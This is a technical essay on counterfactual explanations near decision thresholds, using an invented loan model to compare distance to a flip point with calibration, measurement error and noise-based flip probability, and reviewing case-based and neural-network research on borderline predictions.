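# Counterfactual explanations and borderline predictions near decision thresholds

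## Thresholds, margins and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision names a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand, contest and change decisions. A person can use one without knowing how the model works.

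The gap between an applicant's income and the income that would have changed the decision may be £15,000 or £50. People who see a £50 gap often conclude that the decision was a close call, that the model was unsure, or that the refusal may have been a mistake. Any of these may be true, but the explanation includes none of them. Understanding what it does include requires knowing how a model gets from an application form to a refusal.

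### From score to decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers first compute a score for the input, a number that people often read as a probability, and then compare it with a fixed cut-off called the decision threshold. The decision depends on which side of the threshold the score falls. The inputs whose score equals the threshold make up the decision boundary.

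A case's margin is its distance from a change of decision. That distance can be in score (how many points short an applicant is) or in inputs (how different the applicant would have to be), and the same case can look close by one measure and far by the other. A borderline prediction is one with a small margin.

An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its model uses two features, income and debt. Both are standardised: each value counts how many standard deviations the applicant is above or below the average, so that (0, 0) is a person with average income and average debt. The score is

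s = 2(income) − 1.5(debt)

and the lender approves when s is 0 or more. To read the score as a chance of repayment, the lender uses the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5.

The lender refuses both Applicant A and Applicant B. Applicant A has an income 0.1 standard deviations below average and average debt, which gives a score of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45. Applicant B has an income 0.8 standard deviations below average and debt 0.6 standard deviations above average, which gives a score of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08.

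### The closest input with a different decision

People usually want a counterfactual explanation to give the smallest change that would have got applicant A a loan, not just any sufficient change, such as a large inheritance. In the standard definition, f(x) is the decision on input x, and the counterfactual is the x' that minimises the distance between x and x', subject to f(x') being different from f(x). Scher and Trügler (2022) state this minimisation problem in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add a term that favours changing few features. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's decision, and minimal if it is valid and no closer valid one exists.

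For a linear score like the lender's, a little geometry gives the answer. Collect the weights in a vector, w = (2, −1.5). A change δ in the applicant's features alters the score by the dot product of w and δ. For a step of fixed length, that product is largest when the step points in the direction of w, and it then equals the length of the step times the length of w, which is ||w|| = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. So one unit of movement buys at most 2.5 points of score. An applicant who is |s| points from the threshold must therefore travel at least

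distance = |s| / ||w||

and can get there in that distance by heading straight along w. (If the threshold is some number t instead of 0, |s − t| replaces |s|.) For A the distance is 0.2/2.5 = 0.08. For B it is 2.5/2.5 = 1.0.

The step is −s·w/||w||². For A, this raises income by 0.064 and lowers debt by 0.048. The step ends at a flip point, the name Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) gave in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* to any input on the boundary between two classes.

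| Applicant | (Income, debt) | Score | Probability of repayment | Input distance to boundary | Closest flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.08 | (−0.036, −0.048) |
| B | (−0.8, 0.6) | −2.5 | 0.08 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |

Every input closer to x than the boundary is must receive the same decision as x, as Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*. So no change shorter than 0.08, in any direction, gets A the loan.

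Most models in use are not linear, so a program has to search for the closest point on the boundary. Some neural networks consist of many linear pieces. For these, the same projection gives the distance to a piece of the boundary if the projected point lands on that piece, and *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) uses it in this way. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary treat the general case as an optimisation problem and note that several flip points may tie for closest, although the smallest distance is unique.

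Search procedures can also stop before they reach the threshold. A common one minimises the squared gap between the score and a target, plus a penalty λ times the squared distance travelled. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows that, for a linear score, this produces the step above multiplied by ||w||²/(λ + ||w||²). With λ = 1, applicant A would cover only 86 per cent of the way and end with a score of about −0.03. The lender would still refuse, so the output is not a valid counterfactual explanation, although it looks like one. The step reaches the flip point only as λ goes to zero. Wachter and colleagues handle this by putting the weight on the score term instead and raising it until the solution is close enough to the target.

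How points exactly on the boundary are classified is a smaller technicality that makes no practical difference. The lender approves at a score of exactly 0, so A's closest flip point is already a valid counterfactual. An approved applicant who moves to the boundary is still approved and has to move slightly past it to be rejected. Strictly, this applicant has no minimal counterfactual, because there is always a closer one. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) avoids the problem by assigning boundary points to the other class, and acknowledges that this choice is debatable.

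### What "closest" depends on

The distance of 0.08 depends on two choices unrelated to the lender's decisions. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that existing methods differ in how they formalise closeness, and these differences affect the person who reads the explanation.

One choice is how to measure distance. The calculation above used straight-line distance. Suppose the lender instead adds up the absolute changes in each feature (the Manhattan distance). The smallest change that reaches the threshold then falls entirely on the feature with the largest weight. Applicant A would need an income higher by 0.1 and no change in debt, so the letter would not mention debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend a version of this measure that divides each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data, because it tends to alter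 few features and so gives explanations that people can understand.

The other choice is the scale of the features. Suppose the lender had standardised debt against a population with the same average debt but twice the spread. Every debt figure halves and the weight on debt doubles to −3, so every applicant's score stays the same. But A's distance to the boundary falls from 0.08 to 0.055, and the closest flip point moves. Measured in the old units, reaching it now takes an income higher by 0.03 and a debt lower by 0.09, whereas before it took a larger change in income than in debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, illustrate this with two competing lenders. Scaling by one lender's data makes a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while scaling by the other's makes it equivalent to $10,000,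 so the same applicant may get different explanations from each. They call scaling by the training data "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's side, and would rather measure a change by the money, effort or time it takes the person.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure can change the counterfactuals for a single model, a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the closest inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. One student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, had a prediction slightly above average. In raw units, the closest counterfactual was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they scaled each feature by its spread, it was 3.0 and 34. With the scaled Manhattan distance, the grade average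 stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score fell, again to 34. For another student, the raw units produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

Whether a change counts as tiny depends on the distance measure as well as the model. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary consider distance to a flip point very informative, but say the distance must be meaningful, with the features normalised and weighted by importance.

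### Near the threshold, or uncertain about the outcome

Applicant A is close to the decision threshold and is about as likely to repay as not. These are separate facts that coincide only because the lender set its threshold at 0.5.

If the lender becomes more cautious and requires a 0.90 chance of repayment, the score s must reach ln 9, or about 2.20. The weights are unchanged, so the new boundary is parallel to the old one and further out. (This holds for any rule that applies a cut-off to an invertible, steadily increasing function of a linear score, as *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes.) An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.89 has a score of 2.09, which is 0.11 too low. The distance to the boundary is 0.04, half of A's distance under the old rule. This applicant narrowly fails, and a counterfactual explanation would name a minute change,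 even though the person will very likely repay according to the model. An applicant with exactly even odds, whose repayment is the hardest to predict, is 0.88 from the new boundary and is clearly refused.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty by the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available action, so the amount depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense for a lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1, then for an applicant with a 0.89 probability of repaying, refusing costs an expected 0.89 in lost profit and approving costs an expected 0.99 in defaults, so the lender refuses by a narrow margin. For an applicant with even odds of repaying, refusing costs 0.5 and approving costs 4.5, so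 refusing is clearly better. On this measure the lender's uncertainty peaks at the threshold, whereas uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay peaks at 0.5. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the two peaks fall in the same place, which is probably why people confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

The discussion so far assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. In the lender's case, this means that about 45 of every 100 applicants given a 0.45 probability of repaying will repay. Calibration is a property of groups, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about any one applicant.

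A counterfactual explanation gives no information about calibration. At the original threshold, tripling both of the lender's weights leaves every decision and flip point unchanged. Distances also stay the same, because |s| and ||w|| both triple. But A's probability drops from 0.45 to 0.35, and B's from 0.08 to less than 0.001. At most one of the two models can be calibrated, and no number of counterfactuals would show which one.

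A predicted probability of 0.45, even if well calibrated, doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because similar cases have different outcomes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds for both, but could resolve only the second with a dictionary. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may estimate it at 20 per cent from very little data.

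In the lender's case, aleatoric uncertainty arises because one of two people with identical income and debt may repay while the other defaults. Data on more applicants will not reduce this uncertainty, but adding a feature such as payment history might, if it separates those who repay from those who default. Sokol and colleagues add that a model with more features needs more data, so adding a feature often replaces some of the aleatoric uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty.

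Epistemic uncertainty is highest where the lender has seen few comparable borrowers, and the distance to the boundary can be badly misleading there. For an applicant whose income is eight standard deviations above average and whose debt is two above, the score is 13, the distance to the original boundary is 5.2, and the probability of repayment exceeds 0.99999, even if the lender has never had a similar customer. Sokol and colleagues note that linear models have a built-in assumption that predictions become less uncertain farther from the boundary, whether or not there is data nearby.

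Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, so the usual description of it as the reducible kind can fail. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a very simple case in which all the training data come from one group, whose outcomes are coin flips. In a second group, a hidden fact fixes everyone's outcome, and the data from the first group carry no information about that fact. More data from the first group cannot reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty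 is then at its maximum under definitions based on disagreement, but close to zero under definitions based on how many models remain plausible.

### Three readings of "it could have gone the other way"

When applicant A learns that a slightly higher income and slightly lower debt would have secured the loan, A may well say that the decision could have gone the other way, which can mean at least three things.

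It can mean an input flip, where the same model gives a different decision on a changed input. A valid counterfactual is such an input, so it proves that a flip is possible.

A model flip occurs when another, equally good model decides differently on the same input. Such models often exist, and *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) discusses this situation as predictive multiplicity. But a nearby input flip does not guarantee a model flip. If the lender retrains its model and the new version adds a constant 0.3 to every score, A now scores 0.1 and gets the loan, and B still does not. If retraining instead changes only the two weights, A's score is −0.1 times the weight on income, because A has average debt. That score is negative as long as income counts in an applicant's favour, so the lender refuses A under every such model,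 however close A is to the boundary. Whether a model flip exists depends on how the other models differ from the original, and a counterfactual computed from the original alone does not show this.

Finally, it can mean that the decision is wrong about the person, as when the lender refuses somebody who would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that counterfactual statements describe what the decision-maker believes, "which need not reflect reality". They give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "If you had not been a Capricorn, I would have trusted you less" is then an accurate counterfactual, but it has no bearing on whether the person deserves trust. Scher and Trügler also separate the two questions, testing whether small disturbances of the input would change a prediction, regardless of whether the prediction was correct. They imagine an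 insurer that wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different data would have made no difference. The insurer could show this even if the rejection was wrong.

A correct prediction can also have a very close counterfactual. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a review calling a film a "sorry movie" that should never have been made. A model correctly labelled the review negative, but replacing one "this" with "that" changed the label to positive.

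The cautious lender's case shows that distance from the threshold has no fixed relationship to the chance of error, even when the model is calibrated. Of 100 applicants at 0.89, all refused, about 89 would have repaid, while of 100 at 0.91, all approved, about 9 will default. Both groups lie within 0.05 of the threshold, but the lender is wrong roughly ten times as often about the first. With the threshold at 0.5, refusals like A's are wrong 45 times in 100 and refusals like B's 8 times, so distance predicts error fairly well. Whether a close counterfactual is good evidence of a model flip or of a mistake therefore depends on how real models and data behave, and researchers disagree about that.

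## The view that a nearby counterfactual signals a doubtful output

Engineers treated a nearby case with a different outcome as a warning sign long before anyone offered such a case to a loan applicant as an explanation. The practice comes from systems that classify a new case by a vote among the most similar past cases. The most similar past case with a different outcome is called the nearest unlike neighbour. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to measure confidence in a decision, so that a user could set a minimum and reject any decision below it.

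In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) treat the nearest unlike neighbour as a kind of counterfactual explanation. They note that the few earlier researchers who had considered it for explaining decisions used it more as an indicator of confidence. In their example, an 80 kg man who drank six units of alcohol in one hour on an empty stomach was over the drink-driving limit. Another man of the same weight who drank the same amount on an empty stomach, but over an hour and a half, was under it.

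The second man's case is a good reason to hesitate about the verdict on the first. If the extra half hour made the difference, the verdict depends on somebody's memory of when the drinking began. Otherwise, the two men differ in something nobody recorded, or one of the records is wrong. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004), in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, argue that users can learn from similar cases with different outcomes, but only if the difference does not come from noisy data.

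Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, describe an even closer case. A system classifies a new drinker by comparing them with the three most similar past drinkers. Two were over the limit, with similarities of 0.4 each, and one was under it, with a similarity of 0.75. The similarities total 0.8 for over the limit and 0.75 for under, so the system classifies the new drinker as over the limit, although the most similar past drinker was under it. Bridge and Cummins think that an explanation that hides this is misleading at best and could be dangerous in some fields. They suggest showing the user past cases for both outcomes.

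In all these examples the neighbour is a real person with a known outcome, but a computed counterfactual is an invented applicant. The lender may never have lent to anyone with applicant A's slightly improved finances, let alone been repaid. The counterfactual shows only how the model treats such an applicant, so the claim that nearness means doubt needs a separate argument for computed cases.

However, a dataset often has no real case that is close to the input but has a different outcome. Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases with different outcomes in 20 standard datasets. In nearly all of them, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs differed in only one or two features, and counting almost equal values as equal raised that share only a little. A system that needs a counterfactual with few changes for every decision will usually have to compute one rather than find one in the data.

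### "Even if" explanations

Researchers in the 2000s also used cases near the boundary for the opposite purpose of supporting a decision. Bridge and Cummins imagine a woman in a bar telling a friend not to drive. She could mention someone of the friend's sex and weight who had eaten and drunk the same amounts and was over the limit. Someone who had drunk less and was still over the limit would be a more convincing example, because the friend would then very probably be over it too.

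In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that the nearest past case is often not the best one to show, and that a case between the new one and the decision boundary is more convincing. Bridge and Cummins report that in a test of this idea, an expert preferred the case closer to the boundary in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest case was identical to the new one.

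This kind of explanation can use a hypothetical case instead of a real one. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, survey methods for producing statements such as "even if you doubled your stated income, you would still be refused the loan". They call these semi-factuals, because the input changes but the decision does not. A semi-factual is more convincing when the change is larger.

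A nearby counterfactual suggests doubt because a borderline case leaves little room for a convincing "even if" argument. For applicant B, with an income of −0.8 and a debt of 0.6, the lender could point to a past applicant with an income of −0.4 and a debt of 0.3, who was better placed on both features, scored −1.25 and was still refused. For A, with an income of −0.1 and average debt, almost no such people exist. Anyone who is at least as well placed as A on both features and still falls short must lie in a triangle that extends 0.1 in income and 0.13 in debt. B's triangle extends 1.25 in income and 1.67 in debt, and its area is about 156 times as large. With two features, the area grows with the square of the score margin, and with more features the available space grows faster still.

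If a lender can find no better-placed applicant whom it also refused, the decision may be a close one, or the lender may just have few records. The three retrieval methods that Bridge and Cummins tested found no suitable marginal case for 20, 24 and 41 per cent of queries, and used the nearest case with the same outcome instead. The data covered only 127 drinkers, whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005, so gaps in the data could account for many of these failures.

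People find marginal cases convincing. Doyle and colleagues' original method required an expert to specify, for every feature and class, how much a given difference strengthens an explanation. Bridge and Cummins replaced this with simple rules. The simplest looks at past cases with the predicted outcome and picks the one most similar to a nearby case on the other side of the boundary. They asked 30 staff and students to choose between pairs of explanations for the drink-driving predictions. The simplest rule won 61 of its 90 comparisons, and the expert-designed method won 14. More than half of the participants had already heard of the idea of marginal cases, but the others made much the same choices.

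This evidence concerns persuasion, though. Bridge and Cummins showed participants only correct predictions, so their experiment cannot show whether a marginal case would have supported a wrong one just as persuasively. Aryal and Keane review psychological experiments suggesting that it might. In one, people read about a man who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Those who read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split saw his choice as less of a cause than those who read that another choice would have prevented the reaction. Aryal and Keane conclude that "even if" statements make people accept an outcome and dissuade them from questioning it.

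Other researchers wanted users to judge decisions as well as accept them. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, say that a marginal case helps the user assess whether a classification is justified. Their system works with any model. It alters the features of the new case one at a time, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the smallest alterations. The coefficients show which features matter for this case and in which direction. The system then retrieves the real case most similar on those features for the user to compare with the new one. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe a related method that fits a logistic regression around the new case. As Aryal and Keane explain, this method scores the neighbouring cases with the regression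 and shows the user the one closest to the local boundary.

Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, displayed the retrieved case with an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In a preliminary trial, notes of caution seemed to damage users' confidence. Nugent et al. present this as a drawback, but if the system was uncertain, less confidence was appropriate.

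### How to compute a flip point for each rival class

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied the idea to neural networks, where there may be no similar past case to retrieve. The networks they studied end with a softmax function, which turns the raw outputs into a positive number for each class, with all the numbers adding up to 1. Many people read the largest number as the network's confidence.

Suppose the network assigns input x to class i, and z_i(x) is the softmax score for that class. To find the closest flip point for a rival class j, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solve

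minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z_i(x̂) = z_j(x̂) and z_i(x̂) > z_k(x̂) for every other class k.

The equality puts x̂ on the boundary between i and j, and the inequalities ensure that no third class scores higher there. Further constraints keep x̂ realistic, for example by limiting pixels to their permitted range or requiring a category such as occupation to take exactly one value. Ten classes require nine searches, one for each rival. The smallest of the nine distances is the input margin, and the rival at that distance is the most likely correct class if the decision is wrong.

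The search can get stuck in a local minimum, because the problem may have many. When a direct search fails, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary alter the network so that x lies on the boundary. They then restore the original network in up to ten stages, starting each search from the flip point found at the previous stage. For most of their datasets, this took less than a second per input on a 2017 laptop.

In a second paper from the same year, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) checked the results by running several optimisation programs on a network that distinguishes photographs of ships from photographs of planes. The programs almost always found the same point, but for fewer than 5 per cent of the images some of them found a closer one. A search can overestimate a margin but never underestimate it, because any flip point it finds is at least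 as far away as the closest one. If it finds a flip point at 0.16, the input margin is no more than 0.16. A large result is less certain, because the search may have missed a closer flip point.

Estimates that take less computation do not have this property. A common shortcut treats the network as linear near x and divides the score gap by the slope, as |s|/‖w‖ does for the lender. On the ships and planes, this gave about half the true distance when the boundary was very close, and sometimes a twentieth or less when it was further away. A user who relied on the shortcut would mistake many clear cases for borderline ones. Following the slope until the decision changes works much better. It gave distances that were on average only 6 per cent too long, although for 7 per cent of the images the path left the range of possible images before it reached the boundary.

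### Where the mistakes were

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary split its 60,000 training images in half and trained one network on each half. Each network correctly classified all of its own half and about 97.6 per cent of the other half. Together they misclassified roughly 1,450 images they had not trained on.

The softmax scores were a poor guide to these mistakes, since more than 73 per cent of them had a score of 80 per cent or higher. Distance to a flip point was more useful, because the mistakes almost always lay close to one and the correct classifications tended to lie much further away. For every misclassified image close to a flip point, the correct class was the nearest rival or tied for nearest.

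The two measures can diverge widely. For example, the first network classified an image of an "8" as a "3" with a softmax score of 98 per cent, although the boundary with "8" was only 0.16 away. The next closest boundaries were with "5" at 0.56 and "2" at 0.58, and the furthest was with "4" at 2.16. A user who saw these distances would learn that the "3" was doubtful and that the digit might be an "8".

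The network can give a score of 98 per cent so close to the boundary because its output is very steep there. At the flip point "3" and "8" have equal scores, so neither can exceed 50 per cent, but the score for "3" rises to 98 per cent within a distance of 0.16. If training has made a network overconfident, much as tripling the weights could do to the lender's model, this inflates its scores without inflating its distances. That is the best theoretical reason to prefer distance to a raw softmax score, but it does not apply to a calibrated score or the combined vote of several networks, which are stronger alternatives than the raw score.

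The MNIST results show that mistakes tend to be close to the boundary. But a user needs to know how often a decision close to the boundary is a mistake, which depends on how many correct decisions are just as close. Of the 30,000 images used to train the first network, 9,463 were correctly classified and lay within 0.75 of a flip point. A warning at 0.75 would have flagged nearly a third of the correct decisions on those 30,000 images. A warning at 0.16 would flag far fewer, but it would miss any mistake beyond that distance.

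Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used a dataset from Wisconsin, with 30 measurements from images of cells taken from each of 569 breast masses. They trained a network on 80 per cent of the cases to classify masses as malignant or benign, and it classified 94.7 per cent of the rest correctly. The mean distance to the closest flip point was 0.022 for the mistakes and 0.103 for the correct test cases. Every mistake had a softmax score of at least 97.4 per cent, and the average score was above 99 per cent for both groups.

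That is a large difference in distance, but an error rate of 5.3 per cent on a fifth of the 569 cases (about 114) means only about six mistakes. Another random split could easily have produced a different gap. The two averages also don't show how many correct cases were as close to the boundary as the mistakes. The result agrees with the MNIST result but adds only a little support to it.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary treat a short distance to a flip point as a sign of doubt, but not a large distance as proof that the output is correct. They expect some mistakes to lie far from any flip point, for instance when a training example has the wrong label or belongs to a group that the data barely covers.

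### Changes smaller than the error of measurement

The experiments can show only that predictions with nearby counterfactuals tend to be wrong more often in particular datasets. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also give an argument that does not depend on this pattern. Many inputs are measurements, which have errors. If the closest flip point differs from the recorded input by less than those errors, they say, the prediction is "quite possibly incorrect" and the user should know.

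The lender can make this precise. Suppose its income figures may be off by up to 0.15 in either direction and its debt figures by up to 0.05. The weights are 2 and −1.5, so the score computed from the true figures can differ from the recorded score by at most

2(0.15) + 1.5(0.05) = 0.375.

A's recorded score is −0.2, so the true score may be between −0.575 and 0.175, and the lender's rule might approve A if it had the right figures. B's true score is between −2.875 and −2.125, so the rule would refuse B whatever the true figures are. In general, errors in the record could change a linear model's decision when the sum of each weight's absolute value times the largest possible error in that feature is at least as large as the score margin. For a more complicated model, they could change the decision if any flip point is compatible with the record.

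Whether an input error could reverse a decision depends on which inputs it affects as well as its size. Suppose the lender knows incomes exactly but debts only to within 0.1. That error is larger than A's input margin of 0.08, but it changes the score by at most 0.15, and A is 0.2 short, so the refusal stands. The closest flip point requires a change in income as well, and income is not in doubt. This is why Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tell practitioners to consider the direction of the flip point along with its distance.

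An example from their own work shows how much the direction can matter. Their network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one high earner, the closest flip point reduced working hours from 60 a week to 59.8, a change well within the error of anyone's recollection, but it also changed the person's race, type of employer and type of marriage. No plausible measurement error would produce that combination, so the argument does not apply to this person, however short the distance is on their chosen scale.

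It can help to vary one feature at a time. In *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give a sample report on a 40-year-old unemployed man with two prior arrests, for whom a model recommends refusing bail. The recommendation would stay the same if he had a job or only one prior arrest. It would change if he were at least 54 or had no prior arrests. A 14-year error in his date of birth is very unlikely, but arrest records sometimes belong to a different person with the same name, in which case the recommendation would depend on a clerical mistake. Bridge and Cummins saw an epidemiology expert reason similarly when judging explanations, considering which recorded values were reliable.

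Measurement error also gives distance a clear scale, which it otherwise lacks. The lender can divide the change in each feature by the possible error in that feature and take the largest result as the distance. Measurement errors could then reach a flip point at a distance of 1 or less. On this scale, A is 0.53 from the boundary and B is 6.7. Changing the units of debt no longer affects the distance, because the error changes with them.

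A well-calibrated model already allows for errors in the figures it uses. If the lender trained its model on figures of the same quality as A's, the 0.45 chance that A will repay already reflects those errors. The argument therefore adds nothing to what is known about whether A will repay, but it does give a reason to doubt that the lender's rule would have refused the loan if applied to A's real circumstances.

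For the same reason, the argument works at any threshold. With the same measurement errors, the cautious lender's refusal of the applicant who scored 0.89, only 0.11 short, is also open to doubt. The argument does not give the probability that the true figures lie on the other side of the boundary, which depends on how likely errors of each size and direction are. It therefore supports only the conclusion that the decision is possibly incorrect, where "incorrect" means different from what the rule would decide on accurate data. The lender can often settle the matter by measuring again. Checking A's income against a payslip could change the decision, but no correction to B's figures within the stated errors would.

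## The view that distance to a counterfactual is a poor measure of doubt

Measurement errors could put applicant A on the other side of the decision boundary, but a distance of 0.08 does not determine how likely that is. Scher and Trügler therefore reject Sharma and colleagues' 2020 proposal to use the distance to the closest counterfactual as a general measure of how robust a decision is. They would instead measure the probability that a realistic disturbance of the input changes the decision.

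### The probability that noise changes a decision

Scher and Trügler have in mind disturbances that happen by accident, such as measurement errors or mistakes in data processing. For a case x, let δ be such a disturbance and p_x(δ) its probability density. The density can differ from case to case, since a thermometer, for example, may be less accurate at high temperatures. Let L(x, δ) be 1 if the model decides differently on x + δ than on x, and 0 otherwise. The flip probability is

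P = ∫ L(x, δ) p_x(δ) dδ

and they estimate it by sampling. The lender would write a program that generates plausible errors in A's income and debt, draw 10,000 pairs of errors, add each pair to A's figures and run the model on the results. The share of decisions that change is the estimate. This works with any model, because it needs only the model's decisions, but somebody with expert knowledge has to describe the errors.

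For the lender's linear model, a formula can replace the sampling. Suppose that the errors in income and debt are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The error in the score is then 2 times the income error minus 1.5 times the debt error. This is also normal, with a standard deviation of 2.5σ, or σ||w||. A refusal turns into an approval if the error in the score is at least |s|, which has a probability of

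P = Φ(−|s| / (σ||w||)) = Φ(−d/σ)

where d is the input distance to the boundary and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.1, A's decision flips 21 per cent of the time. B is ten standard deviations from the boundary, so B's decision practically never flips.

Under these assumptions, distance and flip probability put all applicants in the same order. Scher and Trügler acknowledge that the shape of the boundary causes no trouble for linear models, but the noise still can. Suppose the errors in income and debt keep their standard deviation of 0.1 but are always equal, because the same mistake inflates both figures. They largely cancel out in the score, and A's flip probability falls to 0.003 per cent. If instead every error that raises income lowers debt by the same amount, the flip probability is 28 per cent, although A's distance is still 0.08.

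Once the boundary bends, cases at the same distance can have very different flip probabilities even if the noise is independent and equal. These are the figures for two features when the closest flip point is 2σ away:

| Boundary | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.3% |
| Circle around the case | 13.5% |
| Corner, with the case passing both conditions by 2σ | 4.5% |
| Corner, with the case failing both conditions by 1.41σ | 0.6% |

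If the boundary is straight, only errors towards it can change the decision. If it is a circle centred on the case, any error longer than 2σ changes the decision, whatever its direction, and the probability of such an error is e^(−2). Scher and Trügler solve exactly an example with a corner, in which a rule approves applicants only if two features both exceed their cut-offs. An error in either feature can cause an applicant who narrowly passes both to be rejected, whereas an applicant who fails both is approved only if errors lift both features above their cut-offs.

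A circular boundary centred on the applicant is the worst case. No error shorter than the distance d to the boundary can change the decision, so with two features the flip probability cannot exceed e^(−d²/2σ²) for any boundary shape. With σ = 0.1, that limit is e^(−50) for an applicant 1.0 from the boundary. For an applicant at 0.08 it is 73 per cent, and the true probability could be anywhere below that. A decision far from the boundary is therefore almost certain to be stable, provided the lender has described the noise correctly, but a decision close to it may be stable too. The limit becomes less useful as the number of features grows, because small errors in many features combine into a large total error. With ten features, the limit for an applicant 2σ from the boundary is 95 per cent, although the flip probability for a straight boundary is still 2.3 per cent.

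Scher and Trügler compared distance to a counterfactual with flip probability, the chance that noise changes the prediction, on two real datasets. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell two kinds of iris apart, and a neural network to classify radar returns from the ionosphere by 32 features. In both datasets the two measures ranked the test cases partly differently, and their agreement depended on the assumed size of the noise. For cases far from the boundary, the distance kept growing after the flip probability had reached about zero. Changing the assumed pattern of the noise altered the estimated flip probabilities for the irises but hardly affected those for the radar data.

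Scher and Trügler also ran a test with realistic noise. A neural network predicted from ten weather variables whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, was below 10 km. The weather data included ten alternative reconstructions for each point in time, from which they calculated how uncertain the inputs were and how the errors in different inputs were related. Many predictions had a flip probability close to zero and none had one above 50 per cent, which nobody could have worked out from the distances.

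The shape of the boundary may not explain all of the disagreement between the measures. The weather errors varied over time, and Scher and Trügler note that programs find the closest counterfactual only approximately. They also chose not to consider whether the predictions were correct, so their tests cannot show which measure is better at finding wrong predictions.

They recommend sampling only for models with few features, because a large space would need too many samples. That seems too pessimistic if the aim is to estimate a single proportion. With 10,000 independent draws, an estimate of 21 per cent has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, however many features the model has. Describing realistic errors is the harder problem when there are many features. Sampling is also bad at finding rare flips, which can be very close to the original input in a model with many features.

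### Imperceptible changes to clear cases

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Even accurate image classifiers have adversarial examples, including ones made from images that no person would find ambiguous. If nearly every image has a counterfactual that looks identical to it, a counterfactual that looks close does not show that the prediction is doubtful.

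A linear model with many features can make a confident prediction for an input that has a very close counterfactual. Suppose a model scores images of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.25 or −0.25. An image with a score of 3.89 has a probability of 0.98. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 784 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 3.92, which changes the decision, and hardly anyone would see the difference. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) If the direction of each change is random instead, the effects mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by only 0.14. Changing the decision would take a move 28 times as large, so it is very unlikely to happen by accident.

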